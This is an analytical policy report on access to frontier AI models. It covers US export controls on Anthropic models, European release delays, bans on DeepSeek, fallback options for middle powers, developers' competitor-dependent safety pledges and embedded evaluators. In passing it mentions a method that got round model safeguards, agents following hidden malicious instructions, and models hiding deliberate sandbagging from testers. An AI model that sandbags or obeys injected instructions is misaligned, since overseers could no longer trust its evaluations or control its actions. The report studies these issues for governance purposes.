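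The officials' fear was still reasonable when they acted. A small gap in the safeguards can be a sign of a larger one, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats them broadly. The form of the order was harder to justify. According to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials could have asked Anthropic to close the gap within days while the model stayed on sale, or to disable only its hacking-related functions. Anthropic later trained a filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

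### Two named models, and not the next one

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department doesn't have to publish a rule first, so customers get no warning. The letter's legal basis was a regulation against helping foreign military intelligence and a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

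Lawyers doubt that these powers extend so far. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order cancelled. The government lifted the controls before the court could decide whether they were lawful, so the next secretary can try to impose similar ones.

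The order covered "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to a reportedly leaked copy quoted by the America First Policy Institute. The institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If so, Anthropic's foreign engineers could legally have worked with the better model while the order barred them from the weaker one, or just after it stopped doing so.

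Lutnick could have described a level of ability instead of naming products. Mayer Brown suggests that the department use its category for new technologies to publish the technical characteristics that worry it. Such a rule would in principle cover successor models, but someone would have to test each internal model against it, and testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The rule would also give foreign buyers some warning, because they could estimate from it which future models might be covered.

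### What a foreign buyer could have done

No foreign customer caused the order or could have prevented it through better conduct. The loss was modest for general work, because customers could return to Claude Opus 4.8 or buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about 2 points behind Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, or roughly seven weeks of progress. The loss was larger for network defenders, because the leading models differ much more in hacking than in general ability. Companies with international staff had a further problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of employees who use AI.

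The controls alone kept Fable 5 and its successors offline for about a tenth of the time between June and early December. A writer will hardly notice having to use the previous model for 18 days, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model might have to stop using that system until its engineers have tested another.

Buying from a second American company would have helped only partly. On 26 June OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had asked for the limit and that OpenAI said it did not want such arrangements to become the long-term default. For a few days, most foreign buyers could get neither company's newest model, an example of suppliers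 failing together because of one government's actions.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament asked an Anthropic employee about Europe's dependence, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

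### Late releases in Europe before the controls

Before June, Europeans sometimes waited longer than Americans for new models, but mostly for a reason other than export controls. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares US, EU and UK release dates for 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. They found that 11% of the releases came late to the EU or never arrived, against 7% for the UK.

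GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, which must be the total for the EU and UK combined, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. It attributes 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data, and models that handle images, sound or video ran into more trouble than text models. The EU and UK have similar laws, but GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and were slower to explain how they apply.

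The attributions are tentative, as GovAI acknowledges, and nobody has peer-reviewed the report. Companies give the reasons for their own delays, and one that isn't ready has some reason to blame a regulator. The percentages count a minor variant the same as a flagship model, so they don't show how often Europeans went without the best one. GovAI found that the UK never waited for the model at the top of Epoch's index. The EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and programmers could use that model from the first day.

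Meta accounts for a large part of the problem, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. Delays became rarer over time, and GovAI found none for public models in the first five months of 2026. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the EU could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that European policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. That seems right for image and video models, but GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be the greater barrier for the most capable models.

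### Europe's requests for Mythos

Restricted releases had put European governments at a disadvantage before Lutnick's order. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, about 40 organisations got access, and the only one outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). CEPA, a think tank on Europe-US relations, reports that the governor of the Bank of England pressed for access to protect banks and that Germany's cybersecurity office opened talks with Anthropic.

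The EU took much longer. In May OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports both. Commission officials then flew to San Francisco, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much Anthropic could see of European systems while officials used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Lutnick's order interrupted the talks on 12 June.

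ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after Anthropic had announced the first Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, and had not given it to ENISA or the British institute. The five-month delay is within the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. ENISA still gained something by negotiating, because the best open-weight models had not matched even Mythos Preview on the hardest hacking test when the British and American institutes tested one in July. But its advantage over someone who waited and downloaded a model was smaller than one would expect from the effort it made.

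ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Having a second supplier therefore helped the EU deal with Anthropic's reluctance, though it would have been little help against restrictions by the US government.

### Governments that exclude Chinese suppliers

Governments also cut themselves off from foreign models by choice. Within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, several had restricted the company's chatbot:

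| Place | Date | Measure | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data protection authority barred DeepSeek from handling Italians' data | DeepSeek gave inadequate answers about what it collected and why |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Government bodies may not use it | Information could leak to China |
| Australia | February 2025 | Officials must remove it from government devices | A foreign government could demand the data |
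| South Korea | February 2025 | The privacy regulator halted new downloads for about two months | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | State bodies may not use it | The Chinese state could get the data |

None of these grounds concerns the model's capability. The Italian authority had also blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest model on sale, so a lead in capability doesn't seem to protect a supplier from that regulator. The Taiwanese, Australian and Czech measures follow the reasoning that the US applied to the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE and the Russian security firm Kaspersky. CEPA summarises that reasoning as a fear that a foreign government could turn a company against American interests.

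Capability probably influenced the bans indirectly. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store because people thought the model was so good, and few officials would have hurried to ban an app that nobody used. No Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index, so a government that excluded DeepSeek and kept its American suppliers lost almost no capability in ordinary months. It would have lost much only if a Chinese model had made a breakthrough in some narrow field.

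The bans mostly concern the app and online service, which send users' data to DeepSeek. An agency that downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines sends nothing to China, so that concern doesn't apply. But in September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, found that software agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Testers could also miss deliberate hidden behaviour, as they did in the sandbagging experiments. These risks justify keeping Chinese weights away from sensitive systems, but they are weak grounds for banning their use in translation or summarising.

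This has mattered more since June, because nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A country that bans them entirely and then loses access to American models has to use weaker ones.

### Fallbacks for a middle power

A middle power here means a country that is rich enough to buy or train AI models but has no frontier developer, such as the UK, Canada or South Korea. It has five ways to reduce its exposure to US export decisions. The figures below show how far the country would be behind the best model on sale, based on lags that Epoch, CAISI and others have estimated.

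| Option | Months behind in normal times | Months behind after a US cut-off | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers | 0 | About 0 to 3 if the order covers one company; no help if it covers all | Testing and connecting several models |
| A contract that guarantees access | 0 | No help against a legal order | A higher price |
| A copy of a leading model on domestic servers | 0 | As many months as the cut-off has lasted | A US licence and the developer's trust |
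| An open-weight model in reserve | 0 | 4 to 8, perhaps 10 on private tests | Computers to run it, and security checks |
| A domestic model for all work | Probably 6 or more | The same | Training a new model several times a year |

A contract can oblige a supplier to give notice or pay compensation, but it can't make the supplier break American law. Anthropic obeyed Lutnick within hours. A guarantee from the US government would be worth more, for instance a permanent place for an ally's agencies on a list like the one of 26 June. Lutnick had the right to change that list whenever he liked, so the ally would have to negotiate for the US to give up that right.

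A copy of the model on the country's own servers is the strongest guarantee of access, because no one abroad can switch it off, but it becomes outdated. If open-weight models stay six months behind the leader, a copy of the best model is better than an open-weight one for the first six months of a cut-off and worse after that. Few developers would agree to provide a copy, since someone could steal the weights from the foreign servers, and sending them abroad would need a licence if the US controls the model's export.

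Keeping an open-weight model in reserve looks like the best value for most countries. Suppose a government uses the leading American model all year, except for 18 days when it has to use an open-weight model that is six months behind. Its average lag is 6 × 18 / 365, or 0.3 months. Even if cut-offs took up three months of every year, the average would be 1.5 months. A government that used only the open-weight model would always be six months behind. The calculation assumes that the reserve is ready when access is cut off, with staff who know it and enough computers to run it. It also counts every day equally, although Washington might well restrict access during a crisis, when an ally needs the model most.

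### The case against a domestic model

Nobody has published an estimate of how far a typical middle power's own model would lag the frontier, but the gap would probably be no shorter than the Chinese developers' four to eight months. Meta, with far more money than most governments would spend on a model, was about eleven months behind in April 2025. A country that used its own model for everything would always have to accept that gap to avoid losing access to foreign models for a few days.

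A country that trained its own model would still depend on the United States, because the chips are mostly American designs whose export the US government already controls. It would also face limits other than money. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* argued in 2025 that the UK doesn't need to build everything itself, and forecast that the UK would miss its 2030 target for AI computing capacity because of slow planning decisions, limited grid connections and expensive electricity. Electricity used to train a domestic model also can't be used to run a better foreign one.

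The best argument on the other side is that developers may stop releasing open-weight models. Chinese developers can keep their next models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A country with its own developer would also have people who can adapt and test other companies' models, and some bargaining power when it asks for access. Testing skill alone may bring some of that power. The only foreign body with early access to Mythos Preview was a British institute that tests models but doesn't build them, though it did not get Mythos 5.1.

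South Korea is paying companies to build models from scratch, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver from the programme because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen. Requiring companies to build from scratch reduces reliance on foreign components but probably makes the models less capable, since reusing the best available parts is the cheapest way to catch up. The percentage target is also a poor measure of lag, because a model that gets 95% of the top score on an easy test could be a year behind.

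The UK has put more weight on infrastructure. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report* (2026) lists five zones where data centres get priority for power and planning approval, including one at Culham that could reach 500 megawatts, alongside support for British AI companies. India was offering incentives for data centres in 2025, according to Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026). Data centres are the safer investment for a country that doesn't know which companies will lead or which supplier it will lose, since they can run American, open-weight or domestic models. They protect the country only if it owns or controls the machines, because an American cloud company has to obey US government orders even when its data centre is in the UK.

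## Developers' safety commitments that depend on a rival's position

Developers also have to guess how advanced their rivals' models are when they decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under the policy that replaced this promise, Anthropic's duty to pause depends partly on what its competitors have built, which it often can't see.

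### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The strictest applies if Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. While it cannot, it must delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

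Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant". It needs clear evidence to start a pause but only a change of belief to end one. If it can't tell whether a rival is close, it has no duty to pause, and it says that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell.

Anthropic also decides which models count as highly capable. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR estimates that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as before, but it used a different baseline period, so its estimate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's test. In July Anthropic added that a model doesn't pass if it merely keeps progress steady when progress would otherwise have slowed. The lead clause has no effect until Anthropic concludes that one of its models has passed.

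A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safety level and delay its own work until it does. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors is too secretive for Anthropic to have that evidence. If a careless rival is close behind, neither commitment requires a delay, although Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

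Anthropic changed the policy because it thought pausing alone could make the world less safe by letting the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another argument for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could force Anthropic into a costly pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The new rules keep a weaker form of this incentive, because a company that is clearly ahead can still avoid a pause by not calling its model highly capable. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) takes much of the responsibility for the change and points out that Anthropic could always revise its promises, including if other developers didn't make similar ones.

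Three other developers have published conditions of this kind. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on theirs. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, the company would stop developing a model that would uniquely make a catastrophic attack possible, so this commitment would not apply if a rival's model already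 made the same attack possible.

Companies can revise these documents whenever they like. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the competitor clauses. The conditions require different kinds of knowledge:

| Developer | What it must know about rivals | What it can observe | Who makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
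| Anthropic | Whether any rival will soon have a highly capable model, or can show that its risks are contained | Released models, published safety reports, rumours | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Whether a rival's system is dangerous enough and poorly protected | A released system, by testing it | OpenAI, which must announce any change |
| Google DeepMind | Whether other developers protect their models similarly | Published policies, but little of the actual security | Google DeepMind |
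| Meta | Whether existing systems already make the same attack possible | Public models, but not restricted or unreleased ones | Meta |

OpenAI's condition is the easiest to check, because a released model is available to everyone and outsiders can dispute the announcement. Anthropic's lead clause depends on what rivals are about to build, which makes it the hardest to check.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decides how to interpret the policy. Outside reviewers must examine the company's risk reports if the reports cover highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of overseers with no financial stake in the company, approves the reviewers and can ask for more reviews. The reviewers assess the risks of Anthropic's models, and the policy doesn't require them to check the company's beliefs about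 competitors. A separate yearly review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

### How two companies can misjudge each other

Suppose two companies, A and B, measure each model in months of progress from a common starting point. Both sell a model at month 5. A's best unreleased model is at month 10 and B's is at month 6, so A is really 4 months ahead. Each company has promised to pause if it leads by at least 3 months.

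A guesses that B has an unreleased model at month 9. B guesses that A has nothing better than the model A sells. Each company therefore believes it is only one month ahead, so neither pauses. A would have had to pause if it had known the facts.

Suppose instead that B's best unreleased model is at month 9. B still assumes that A has nothing beyond month 5, so it believes it leads by 4 months and pauses, when it is actually a month behind. If A releases nothing in the meantime, B sees no sign of A's progress and may go on pausing while it falls further behind. B's models may become safer, but A's are more capable and get no extra safety work.

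Even perfect knowledge would buy only a short pause in the first case. If A stops while B continues, A's lead drops below 3 months after one month, and its duty to pause ends. In general:

longest required pause = true lead − smallest lead that counts as significant

Anthropic is more likely to miss a required pause than to pause by mistake, because its wording requires clear evidence of a lead. Suppose "clear" means 90% confidence, "significant" means 3 months, and a rival is holding back between 1 and 6 months of progress, with every amount in that range equally likely. There is then a 90% chance that the rival is holding back no more than 5.5 months, so Anthropic's best model would have to be at least 8.5 months ahead of the best model the rival sells. The published guesses put the best internal models 2 to 6 months ahead of the public frontier, so a gap that large would almost never occur.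 If Anthropic knew that the rival was holding back only 2 months of progress, a gap of 5 months would be enough.

### Proposals to supply the missing knowledge

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that AI companies were close to fully automating their own research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should therefore develop a way to slow it down. IFP, the think tank that published the 23 recommendations by Fist, Khan and colleagues, found empirical support for the first claim but thought the other two rested more on qualitative arguments. It also considered the term "pacing" vague.

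IFP would replace the vague idea with thresholds, and officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or to serving customers. IFP also wants CAISI and industry to develop technology for verifying what AI data centres are doing, and to build one data centre that others can fully check. These measures would show whether a company had slowed down more reliably than they would show how good its models were. But a threshold that applies to a company's own activities would reduce the need to know who is ahead.

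On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

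Outside tests of finished models can't replace such access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### What companies have done since September

OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information.

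UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes three levels of access, of which only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has the lowest and needs permission to publish. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered on its promise, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

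These evaluators also don't solve the problem of the two companies, because nobody has asked them to compare the developer they assess with another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A single organisation could solve the problem by testing both companies' best internal models and announcing only whether the gap exceeded an agreed size. In the first example, A would then have learned that it had to pause.

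Such an announcement could also make matters worse, because B would learn that it was behind and might cut its safety work to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found in a mathematical model of an AI race that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's abilities. The teams in the model had made no promises to pause, so the result applies less to companies that would keep such promises.

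Anthropic has since slowed down in ways that don't appear to depend on its rivals. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new frontier models. The company also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. A company can keep promises like the 14-day wait without knowing anything about its competitors. But a pause in releases makes it harder for others to tell how advanced Anthropic's models are, so a rival could wrongly conclude that it had taken the lead.

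Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Such laws would also bind companies that had made no safety commitments.

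### Objections

American antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to joint limits. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown this way, however good its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe work. Companies would face less legal risk if they researched safety together and each set its own timetable. Embedded evaluators raise fewer antitrust problems because a company can admit them without an agreement with a competitor.

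Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would protect large companies from new competitors, which may be unable to bear the burden. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could help the leader keep its position. That risk is a stronger argument against letting companies write the limits than against having a government set and enforce them.

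The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, and that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The payments average less than 1% of Accenture's annual revenue, but its managers still have a reason to keep such a large customer. METR's right to publish without approval probably matters more than its indirect link to Anthropic through a funder. METR's small size is a larger problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

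Secrecy limits what even a larger team could tell rivals. Clubic reports that Anthropic usually withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. This is sensible, but the same concern might lead a company to refuse to let one organisation examine both it and a competitor.

As far as is publicly known, none of the evaluators works inside a Chinese developer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require either side to reveal how capable its models are.

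Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six months on several measures. If all American developers stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap would close in about six months. If the Americans halved their speed, it would take about a year. It could take longer if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, or if the American lead is larger among unreleased models. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants the US to keep its export controls while it slows down.
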